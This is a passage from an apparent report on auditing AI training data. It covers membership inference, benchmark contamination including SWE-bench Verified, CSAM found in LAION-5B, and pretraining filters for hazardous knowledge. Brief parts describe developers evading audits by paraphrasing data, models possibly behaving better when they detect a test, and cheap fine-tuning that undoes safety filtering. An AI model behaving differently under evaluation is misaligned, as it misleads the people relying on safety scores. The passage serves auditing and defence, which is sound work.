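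An author might test whether a model was trained on their book by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the published text and to unpublished drafts, which the developer can't have crawled. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical in which this test fails. Suppose J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen Leo Osborne, and a developer removes every excerpt of the *Harry Potter* books from its training data. The model will still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia. The test can't separate the effect of training on a book from the effect of training on what other people wrote after it was published.

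Zhang and colleagues' argument is strongest against claims about a single text that are based on a modest difference in scores. The same objection applies to the matched comparison used to measure memorisation. But they accept long word-for-word extraction as proof that a text was used in training. Their argument is also weaker for open models such as OLMo 2, because researchers can sometimes repeat a stage of training without the text.

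### Random strings

Authors can get a known false-positive rate if they prepare before publishing. Suppose a news site lists 1,000 random strings, picks one by lot and hides it in the code of its web pages. It keeps the other 999 secret. Once a new model comes out, the site ranks all 1,000 strings by their loss. If the model never trained on the chosen string, that string is equally likely to take any rank. In general, for N possible strings,

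false-positive rate ≤ k / N

when the site claims a match only if the chosen string ranks among the top k. With k = 10 and N = 1,000, the rate is at most 1 per cent. Nobody has to retrain the model, because the site made the random choice itself. Nor does the *Harry Potter* problem arise, since nobody writes fan fiction about a meaningless string.

*Statistically principled measurement of large language models by spiking the training data* (Wei, 2026) describes a rights holder who puts the same random string in every document of a collection. A string that appeared only once would probably leave too faint a trace to detect. Tests on the Hubble models, which were trained on text inserted a known number of times, support this approach, since detection improved as the number of copies rose.

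Watermarking uses the same principle with ordinary words. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the publisher's software slightly favours words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text may pick up the preference, and the publisher can calculate how unlikely such a preference would be by chance.

Planting strings in a text before publication can't help an author whose book came out ten years ago. The publisher usually needs the model's token probabilities to rank the strings, and a developer's cleaning software may remove strings hidden in a page's code before training. A positive result shows only that the string reached the training data, possibly through another site that copied the page. It doesn't prove that every article carrying the string was used.

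### Testing a whole collection

Many weak signals can add up to strong evidence. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, the test needed 13 matched pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. It needed 14 pairs when the reference was a model that Ai2 had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when the reference was an older published version of the model.

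A newspaper with thousands of articles is therefore in a much better position than a blogger with one. But it needs comparable articles that the model never trained on, and having more articles doesn't correct for a poorly matched comparison set. When Banaei and colleagues used Stack Exchange posts as the comparison for 13 arXiv papers that had not been inserted into the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The *Harry Potter* objection applies to collections too, since a famous newspaper's articles are all quoted elsewhere.

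### Guessing the missing word

Most commercial models don't provide the probabilities these tests need. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only the model's answers. A small language model finds words in a passage that are hard to guess from the context. The tester hides them one at a time and asks the model being tested to fill each gap. In one example, a speaker tells someone far outside her inner circle that he is practically a hexagon, and the hidden word is "hexagon". A model that supplies it was probably trained on the passage.

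The researchers hid words in passages from novels and counted a passage as memorised if GPT-4 recovered at least two of the hidden words. When these were characters' names, 82.2 per cent of the passages flagged as memorised were in the training data, and the test found 75.3 per cent of the passages that were in it. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 to continue each passage and measured how closely the result matched the original, only 56.8 per cent of the flagged passages were in the training data.

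About half of the passages were members, so the first figure is better than it would be in practice. The two percentages imply a false-positive rate of roughly 16 per cent. If only one passage in a hundred were a member, fewer than 5 per cent of the flagged passages would be members. The members also came from popular older books and the non-members from books published in 2023, so GPT-4 could have learned some of the names from reviews or summaries. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge the difference in dates.

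A further experiment tested 100 *New York Times* articles from the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, with 100 CNN articles from 2023 as non-members. In the most precise version of the test, 70 per cent of the articles flagged as training data were from the *Times*, but the test flagged only 14 per cent of the *Times* articles. The two groups differed in both publisher and date, which may partly explain even this modest result.

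*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) proposes another test for models that return only text. The tester gives the model the beginning of a document, collects many continuations and measures how much they overlap with the real ending. Neither method alone gives an author a false-positive rate that would satisfy Zhang and colleagues.

### Evidence against a developer that rewords its data

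In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) model a copyright dispute involving a prosecutor who can only query the language model, a developer who may have paraphrased the copyrighted text before training on it, and a judge who can't see the training data. They argue that a test is unreliable as evidence if paraphrasing the text can reverse the result.

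To see whether it can, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on text from five sources in three passes. They then repeated the fine-tuning with paraphrases by other language models, and again with paraphrases stripped of headings, names, numbers and dates. They always tested the models on the original wording. The table gives the share of members that the best test, a comparison with a reference model, identified at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The models in the table were fine-tuned with a method that takes little compute and changes only a small set of added weights.

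| Source | Original text | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, with facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 20.0% | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| Wikipedia | 16.4% | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Web pages | 18.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacker News | 12.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| PubMed | 19.0% | 7.2% | 5.8% |

Paraphrasing removed more than half of the detections for every source. It was less effective when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, and the tests still had an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 in that case. Ertan and colleagues reply that a judge needs a stable threshold, and that paraphrasing shifts the scores enough to make any threshold unreliable.

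They also claim that the models learned the content equally well from the paraphrases. The evidence for this is weak, because the scores used to measure learning barely changed with training. Language models acting as judges gave an average score of 47.8 before any fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the original text and 52.8 after training on the paraphrases.

This problem can arise even when a developer isn't hiding anything. The Olmo 3 team had another model rewrite web pages about maths to make better training data. Rewriting would probably also destroy a hidden random string, so even an author who had planted one could be unable to prove that their text was used.

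Courts have so far had better evidence than a model's behaviour. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the American case about training on books, the judge relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions. *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, which Liu cites, led to an inspection of the training data. Evidence from a model's behaviour can also disappear. Ravichander and colleagues report that by May 2024 GPT-4 had stopped reproducing the articles in the *New York Times* exhibit almost word for word, so anyone who finds such an output should record it at once.

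### What an author, a patient and a deployer can establish

If a model recites long stretches of a book's distinctive prose, the author can show that it was trained on the book or a very close copy. A publisher that planted random strings in its archive, or that has a large set of comparable unpublished articles, may be able to show that a developer used the archive. An author with one obscure book can use neither method, and a low test score doesn't show that the book was left out. That author would do better to ask a court for the developer's records.

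The mere fact that a patient's record was in the training data can be private. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced this kind of test and used hospital discharge records as one of its examples. If a clinic trained a model only on the records of people with HIV, anyone who learned that a man's record was used would learn his diagnosis. Current tests are weak, which gives him some protection against a stranger, particularly if his record appeared only once in a huge pretraining corpus. He has less protection if the clinic fine-tuned a model with several passes over a few thousand records. Because the tests are weak, he also can't use one to confirm that the clinic left his record out, so he has to rely on the clinic or on an auditor who can inspect the training data.

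A deployer more often wants to know about a collection, such as the 300 questions it uses to choose between models. It could write 300 more of the same kind and difficulty, publish a randomly chosen half of the 600, and later compare the probabilities a model assigns to each half. If the probabilities were clearly higher for the published half, that would be good evidence that those questions or close copies of them were in the training data. With a closed model that returns only text, the deployer would have to compare the answers instead, and could easily miss a small amount of leakage.

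## Benchmark contamination

Most deployers choose a model partly by its scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a way of marking the answers. Anyone can download most of the popular ones, and a developer's web crawler can collect them too. Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants of them in the training data. It can raise a model's score without raising its ability, so a hospital that picks the model with the best medical exam score may be picking one whose training data included the exam.

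### Degrees of contamination

The training data may contain only the test questions, for instance because the test's makers withheld the answers. It may also contain answers or full worked solutions, which give the model more to learn from. Paraphrases and translations of test material also count as contamination. In the weakest form of contamination, the training data may contain only discussion of the test, such as a forum thread about a tricky question.

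Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, measured how strong a trace some of these forms leave. They trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, a little further on ordinary text mixed with questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Each question appeared four times. They then calculated the difference between the model's loss on these questions and its loss on other SQuAD questions, and subtracted the same difference for a model trained further on the ordinary text alone.

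On a standardised scale where 0 means no trace, exact questions with answers averaged 1.01 over five training runs. Paraphrases averaged 0.70, and questions with their words shuffled averaged 0.44. Answers alone averaged −0.01, effectively no trace. The paraphrase runs used 138 questions and the others 200, so the comparison isn't quite even, but the order was the same in all five runs.

### Exposure and inflated scores

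A trace of this kind shows exposure, meaning that the test was in the training data. It doesn't show that the model's score is too high. If a fraction a of the questions leaked, the score rises by

inflation = a × (accuracy on the leaked questions − accuracy on them without the leak)

If 20 per cent of a test leaked, and the model gets 90 per cent of the leaked questions right when it would otherwise have got 70 per cent, its score is 4 points too high. If it would have answered all of them correctly anyway, the leak adds nothing. For example, finding GSM8K in Olmo 3's data was not enough for Ai2 to work out how many points the copy added to the model's score.

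The effect of contamination on test scores depends on how the model was trained on the leaked questions. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to reason step by step. When the training examples included test questions with worked answers, the model's average score on six maths and science tests was 8.8 points higher than after training without them. When they instead used the test questions in a short round of reinforcement learning, where the model had to work out its own answers, they saw no significant difference.

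### An experiment with the MATH test

To measure how much contamination inflates a commercial model's score, someone would have to retrain the model without the test. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, instead trained dozens of small models with 34 to 344 million weights. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions (about 1.4 million tokens), into web text and trained one model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

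Models trained on up to ten copies of the test solved hardly any more problems than clean models did. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies, and with the most copies the models got nearly everything right. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2 per cent of the training text, probably a far larger share than any one test has in a commercial corpus. But larger models need fewer copies, and in the Hubble experiments a single copy was sometimes enough. Scores on multiple-choice tests may also be easier to inflate, since the model only has to make the right option slightly more probable than the others, whereas a MATH solution can run to hundreds of tokens.

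Even one copy of MATH lowered the models' loss on its solutions. To judge how much this was worth, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses:

loss = E + C × (training compute)^(−α)

C and α are constants. As compute grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E, the lowest value the curve allows. For models trained on clean text, E was 3.594. Almost all the models trained with one copy of MATH in their data had a loss below this. If the curve holds, no amount of compute spent on the clean text would lower the loss as much as adding a single copy of the test.

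That is a bold extrapolation from five small model sizes. One copy also exposed the models to 5,000 solutions in MATH's style, which may be rare in ordinary web text, so some of the drop may come from learning the style. Comparing results on similar problems left out of the training data would separate the effect of learning the style from that of seeing the specific problems.

When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones, which solved almost none. The contaminated models had learned the text of the solutions but no mathematics. However, these models were too small to do competition maths. A stronger model might learn a method from a leaked solution and apply it to other problems.

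Further training weakened the effect. Training some models for up to 16 times as long on fresh web text raised the loss on MATH for heavily contaminated models and lowered it for lightly contaminated ones. Training on MATH's official practice problems, which is legitimate, helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and hurt those that had seen more. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the contaminated models forgot memorised solutions faster than they learned maths. If a model's score falls after further training, the model may therefore have forgotten memorised answers.

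Long answers are also harder to recite, because one wrong token can throw the model off course. On the other hand, each token it gets right makes the memorised text easier to recognise. The researchers found that the loss on the t-th token of a solution usually falls towards a constant, with the rest shrinking as A × t^(−α), where A and α now describe progress through the solution. When the constant is close to zero, the probability of reciting T tokens is about

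P(T) = exp(−A × (T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α))

For example, if A is 0.5 and α is 0.8, the probability falls from 2.3 per cent for 100 tokens to 0.06 per cent for 1,000. If α is 1.5, it falls only from 41 to 38 per cent over the same lengths, so a model that starts correctly will probably finish correctly.

The scores so far come from always picking the most likely token. When tokens were instead picked at random according to their probabilities, models that had trained on 1,000 copies scored up to 40 times lower. The accuracy of the largest model trained with 316 copies fell by about 45 per cent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100 per cent on solutions of 400 tokens. A deployer who sees a similar drop on long answers has reason to suspect recitation, although models with little or no contamination also lost about half their score.

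### How small a leak an audit can find

An outsider who suspects a leak can run a detector, such as a membership inference test, on every question in a benchmark and average the results. Shihab and colleagues worked out how small a leak this could reveal. They describe a detector by its efficacy:

e = (average score of leaked questions − average score of clean questions) / standard deviation of clean scores

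The standard deviation is a measure of how much the clean scores vary. If a fraction a of the m questions leaked, the average for the whole test shifts by a × e standard deviations. Chance alone typically moves an average of m questions by 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift is a × e × √m times the size of the noise. An auditor who wants at most a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of catching a real leak needs this number to be about 2.486. The smallest leak the audit can reliably find is therefore

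a = 2.486 / (e × √m)

With a detector efficacy of 0.5 and 500 questions, the leaked share must reach 2.486 / (0.5 × 22.4), or 22 per cent (about 110 questions), before the audit has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the leak. To detect a leak of 5 per cent with the same detector, the auditor would need about 9,900 questions, nearly twice as many as the MATH test set contains.

| Efficacy of the detector | 100 questions | 500 questions | 1,000 questions | 5,000 questions |
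|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 44.5% | 31.5% | 14.1% |
| 0.5 | 49.7% | 22.2% | 15.7% | 7.0% |
| 1.0 | 24.9% | 11.1% | 7.9% | 3.5% |

An efficacy of 0.5 is a reasonable guess for a modest leak. In an early version of the SQuAD experiment, the best detector reached 0.74 for exact copies and 0.34 for shuffled ones. A leak near the limit could also easily change a model's place in a ranking. If the model would score 75 per cent without the leak and gets every leaked question right, a 22 per cent leak adds 5.5 points.

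The formula assumes that the auditor knows exactly how the model scores on clean questions. With 250 clean questions for comparison, an auditor could reliably find a leak in the 500-question test only if it reached about 39 per cent.

Shihab and colleagues also found the formula unreliable for small audits. They used it to plan audits in nine settings where they knew which texts the model had seen and their checks found no other difference between seen and unseen texts. The formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items, which should have caught a 20 per cent leak 80 per cent of the time. The actual detection rate was lower in all nine settings, ranging from 1 to 74 per cent. They suspect that the approximation behind the formula is inaccurate for such small samples. Simulating the audit beforehand worked better, but that requires known examples of both leaked and clean items, which auditors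 of closed models rarely have.

A report that an audit found no contamination therefore means little unless the auditor also gives the smallest leak it would have found.

### Detectors on real models

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three leading methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion weights. The tests were mostly of whether each method could identify which part of a dataset a model had trained on, since many benchmarks have a practice set that developers may train on and a test set that they should not. The methods were correct in 201 of 335 tasks, or 60 per cent, with inconclusive answers counted as failures.

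One method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares the suspect questions with a similar set that the model has never seen. It worked well when the two sets were alike. But it wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 tested had trained on the practice sets of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and DROP, a reading test. Zarzecki and colleagues think it picked up a difference between the practice and test questions, perhaps in difficulty or style. Early membership tests also picked up differences between the sets they compared, which made them look better than they were.

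Another method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, avoids the need for unseen questions by having a language model write imitations. When that model was trained on only 2,000 documents, its imitations were so poor that a simple classifier could usually spot them, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. It was right in 23 when the model was trained on nearly all of the source text, but few benchmarks contain that much text.

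The third method, CoDeC, puts another question from the same test in front of each question. An extra example usually helps a model, but it helps less if the model has already learned the material. CoDeC could roughly separate familiar sources from unfamiliar ones, but it couldn't reliably separate a test's practice questions from its test questions. The researchers ran all three methods with default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. They conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace open records of where the data came from.

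Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models. Wang and colleagues tried ten detectors on models they had deliberately contaminated and found that many did little better than guessing on finished reasoning models, even though the models' benchmark scores were still inflated. An auditor usually has only a question and its final answer, while the model trained on a long worked solution. Contaminated models also became more confident on similar questions they hadn't trained on, which reduced the difference between seen and unseen questions that the detectors look for. A clean result for a reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that its developer kept the test out of the training data.

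### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can fix problems in real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty marking and contamination as the reasons.

The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each one, the model gets a report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. The reports and the human-written fixes are all public, and many model developers train on such code.

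The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI investigated why. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. If none of the 82 can be solved honestly, the highest honest score on the 500-problem benchmark is about 84 per cent.

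GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the Django project, required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. Training on Django's release notes would have been enough to provide this information, even without a copy of the test.

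OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, in up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the human-written fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact pattern that one fix had changed and the line numbers where it appeared.

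This is strong evidence of exposure, though some examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 produced one two-line fix after a hint that nearly revealed it, and a good programmer might have written the same lines. Guessing a comment word for word is much harder. GPT-5 also had access to the official fixes while it asked its questions, and OpenAI relied on another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

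The evidence for inflation is weaker. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't say how many points this added. It does explain how the two faults made each other worse. If a test required a name that the problem didn't mention, a model that had never seen the fix would fail, while one that remembered the name could pass. A higher score near the top of the ranking could therefore reflect more exposure to the problems.

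OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, mostly because of bad tests or descriptions. By then the best score on the benchmark's public part had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Even a benchmark with little contamination can rank models wrongly, so a company choosing a coding assistant would do well to try the candidates on its own code.

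### Tests that work without the training data

A deployer can avoid most of these problems by using questions that could not have been in the training data. The most direct way is to write new questions and keep them private. OpenAI did this for GDPval, a test of professional work in which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers mark the results. This is expensive, and small tests are imprecise. A score of 80 per cent on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way.

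A test can also be hard to keep private. To test a closed model, the deployer has to send the questions to the company that runs it, and OpenAI lists user data among its training sources. The deployer should check that the contract forbids training on its queries and replace the questions from time to time. Outsiders also can't check whether a private test is any good.

Another option is to test the model on questions written after its training cutoff. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, gives the example of LiveBench, which draws on recent sources and marks answers objectively. The deployer has to trust the developer's stated cutoff date, which may not cover later rounds of training, and has to turn off web search during the test. New questions may also be close copies of old ones, or harder. A lower score on the new questions points to contamination only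 if the two sets are equally difficult. A check that takes less work is to change the names and numbers in an existing test, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with MATH, and see how far the score falls.

Unsolved problems protect against contamination even better, because there is no known answer to leak. Solutions to them are hard to mark, so Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses problems whose solutions a program can check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows filled with +1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is extremely hard, but a computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. In other areas of mathematics, proof-checking software can mark the solutions.

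djbinder reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. No model could have memorised a proof that nobody had written, so these results show that high scores in mathematics don't come only from recall.

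A problem listed as unsolved can have a solution in the training data. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that some problems on a well-known list of open questions had been solved years earlier. After OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids, an academic suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

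A list of successes also shows little about how often a model fails. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI's October 2026 release covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model, a success rate of about 9 per cent. Readers could not work out that rate from the 372 results alone. Each problem also works as a test only once, since the published solution can end up in the next model's training data. A hospital that wants to know whether a model will copy a patient's dose correctly into a letter needs its own private questions, because it can learn very little about this from a new theorem.

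### Contaminated safety tests

Developers and deployers also use benchmarks to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and contamination can push these decisions in either direction. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of one risk level in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing severe risks. If such a test leaks into the training data, the model looks more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. This may delay a release unnecessarily, but it is the safer error. The faulty marking in SWE-bench Verified had the opposite effect, making models look less capable than they were.

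A leak in a test of good behaviour is more worrying, because it makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a public test contains 1,000 harmful requests, and 600 of them were in the training data with suitable refusals. The model refuses all 600 but only 90 per cent of the other 400, so it scores 96 per cent. A deployer would expect about 4 failures in every 100 harmful requests of this kind but get about 10.

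The developer may have done nothing dishonest. Training on harmful requests with good refusals is a normal way to make a model safer, and some of the improvement may carry over to new requests. But once a developer has trained on a set of requests, it can no longer use them to measure how well the model handles unfamiliar ones. A deployer without access to the training data can still write a few hundred new requests based on what its own users might ask, keep them private and compare the model's refusal rate on them with the published one.

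New questions do not prevent a model from detecting that it is being tested. The model may still behave better than usual because the situation looks artificial. Contamination could make this more likely, because a model trained on articles about a safety test might recognise the same kind of scenario in different words.

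## Illegal, hazardous and planted material in training data

A leaked test question does harm only if someone relies on the score. Other content is a concern just by being in the training data, such as images that are illegal to possess, science that could help someone make a weapon, and text that an attacker planted to change how the model behaves. A hospital or a bank might want to know about all of it, but whether it needs to depends on what it could do with the information and whether the developer has that information.

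### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German nonprofit, compiled it from Common Crawl, the archive that also supplied most of Olmo 3's text. People who train a model on the dataset download the images themselves. The makers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, used parts of it.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that the links led to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Others had already suspected this, and 404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders knew such images might get into their datasets. But nobody had measured the problem, partly because private researchers cannot legally search for these images.

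Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory. Its announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, says the researchers viewed none of the abuse images. He explained the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The team sent links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces an image to a fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. By default the service accepts about five links a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years. The team therefore started with images that LAION's own software had rated as probably sexual. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is allowed to view such material, checked the matches.

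The team then used each confirmed match to find others, looking for images that a model would represent in a similar way and sending those to PhotoDNA too. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches in one part of the dataset led to 2,773 similar images, of which about 1,954 were still online. Of those still online, 88 also matched, or about one in 22.

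In all, the team found 1,008 links, or one in every 5.8 million. About 30 per cent of the links it checked were dead. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. When it announced a cleaned version, LAION (2024) reported that it had compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. It calls 2,236 an upper limit on links to suspected material known to those organisations, and says many of the links are probably dead. But LAION used exact fingerprints, which miss any image that has been altered even slightly, and the organisations' lists don't include images that nobody has reported. The number of illegal images could therefore be higher than 2,236.

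Publishing a corrected dataset also posed a problem, because anyone could compare it with the old version to get a list of links to abuse images. LAION dealt with this by removing tens of millions of other links at the same time.

### Who could look, and what a deployer needs to know

Thiel told Hendrix that his team could do the analysis only because LAION was open about its data. He suspected that other image models had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders had no links to send to PhotoDNA. He added that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had better safeguards, but that in some cases their makers had said less about the training data.

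A developer can run the same check on its own files. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected items of child sexual abuse material in data it had gathered for AI training in 2025, and removed them before training. The total may be too high because Amazon tends to over-report, according to NewsX. Amazon said the material came from external sources but that it could give no further details, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Child protection officials complained that the lack of detail could stop the police from tracing victims.

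A company that deploys a finished image model has the weights but not the training pictures, so its main concern is whether the model can produce abuse images. Removing the illegal pictures from the training data might not prevent this, because a model can combine ordinary pictures of children with pictures of adult sex. Thiel listed the presence of both among the factors that gave early Stable Diffusion models this ability.

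In many countries, a deployer can't legally test for this ability because generating such an image is a crime. It therefore has an unusually good reason to ask about the training data. An auditor can tell the deployer most of what it needs to know, without showing it any files, by confirming that the developer kept sexual images out and compared the rest with the lists of known abuse images.

Withdrawing a model is much harder than withdrawing a dataset. The Stanford report recommended that people stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. In 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Thiel estimated that people had probably made thousands of other models from it by then.

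### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Text about dangerous science is usually legal, and much of it is in ordinary research papers. Developers normally let a model learn from it and then train the model to refuse dangerous questions. This works badly for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can undo the refusals with a little fine-tuning. Several groups have instead tried removing the text before pretraining.

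In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. A program searched every document for suspicious terms and flagged those that contained enough of them. In the strictest version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last part of training and put some of them back. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

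The researchers tested the models trained on filtered data with questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Anyone could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers discarded the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder version, which scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability in other subjects.

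The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods.

Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents that a classifier rated as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model's lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The team saw no significant drop on ordinary tests. The unfiltered model already knew little about the subject, which left little room for filtering to lower its score.

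Chen and colleagues also found it hard to judge a filter in advance. A large, compute-intensive classifier was the most accurate at sorting documents that a language model had written for the purpose. But when they added it as a second check on real training data, the finished model's hazardous score rose slightly, probably because the invented documents were too unlike real web pages.

Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences on otherwise harmless pages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations in English pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered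 model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about one 30th of the compute. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, and other subjects were unaffected.

In their experiments, both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models that predict protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. Larger models lost more ability on viral proteins, but their predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

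But retraining on the removed proteins restored the lost ability, and the computing cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could also undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100. This assumes the person already has suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues think collecting it may be the real obstacle. They note that the makers of the test they used spent over $200,000 on the questions and accompanying documents. Filtering probably stops an amateur from recovering the knowledge, but it won't stop a well-funded expert.

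### When someone supplies the missing text

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given a particular abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A model with a search tool could find such text itself, though the user could often have found it too.

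Post-training can help here. One method disrupts the model's internal processing of a subject, and models trained this way did badly on the questions even when given the abstract. But no combination of protections withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

A deployer can test whether a model answers questions about dangerous science, but can't always tell why it fails. The developer may have removed the relevant text from the training data, or post-training may have suppressed the knowledge, and the answers may look alike in both cases. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the suppressed knowledge soon came back, while the filtered models still lacked it. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore restore dangerous knowledge by accident. It should ask which method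 the developer used, or repeat the test after fine-tuning.

Asking a developer what it filtered from its training data may not get a useful answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the documents published with models. It also says that filtering seems to give lasting protection when the filtered material covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a narrow scientific topic or a simple tendency such as rudeness.

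### Toxic text can make a model easier to correct

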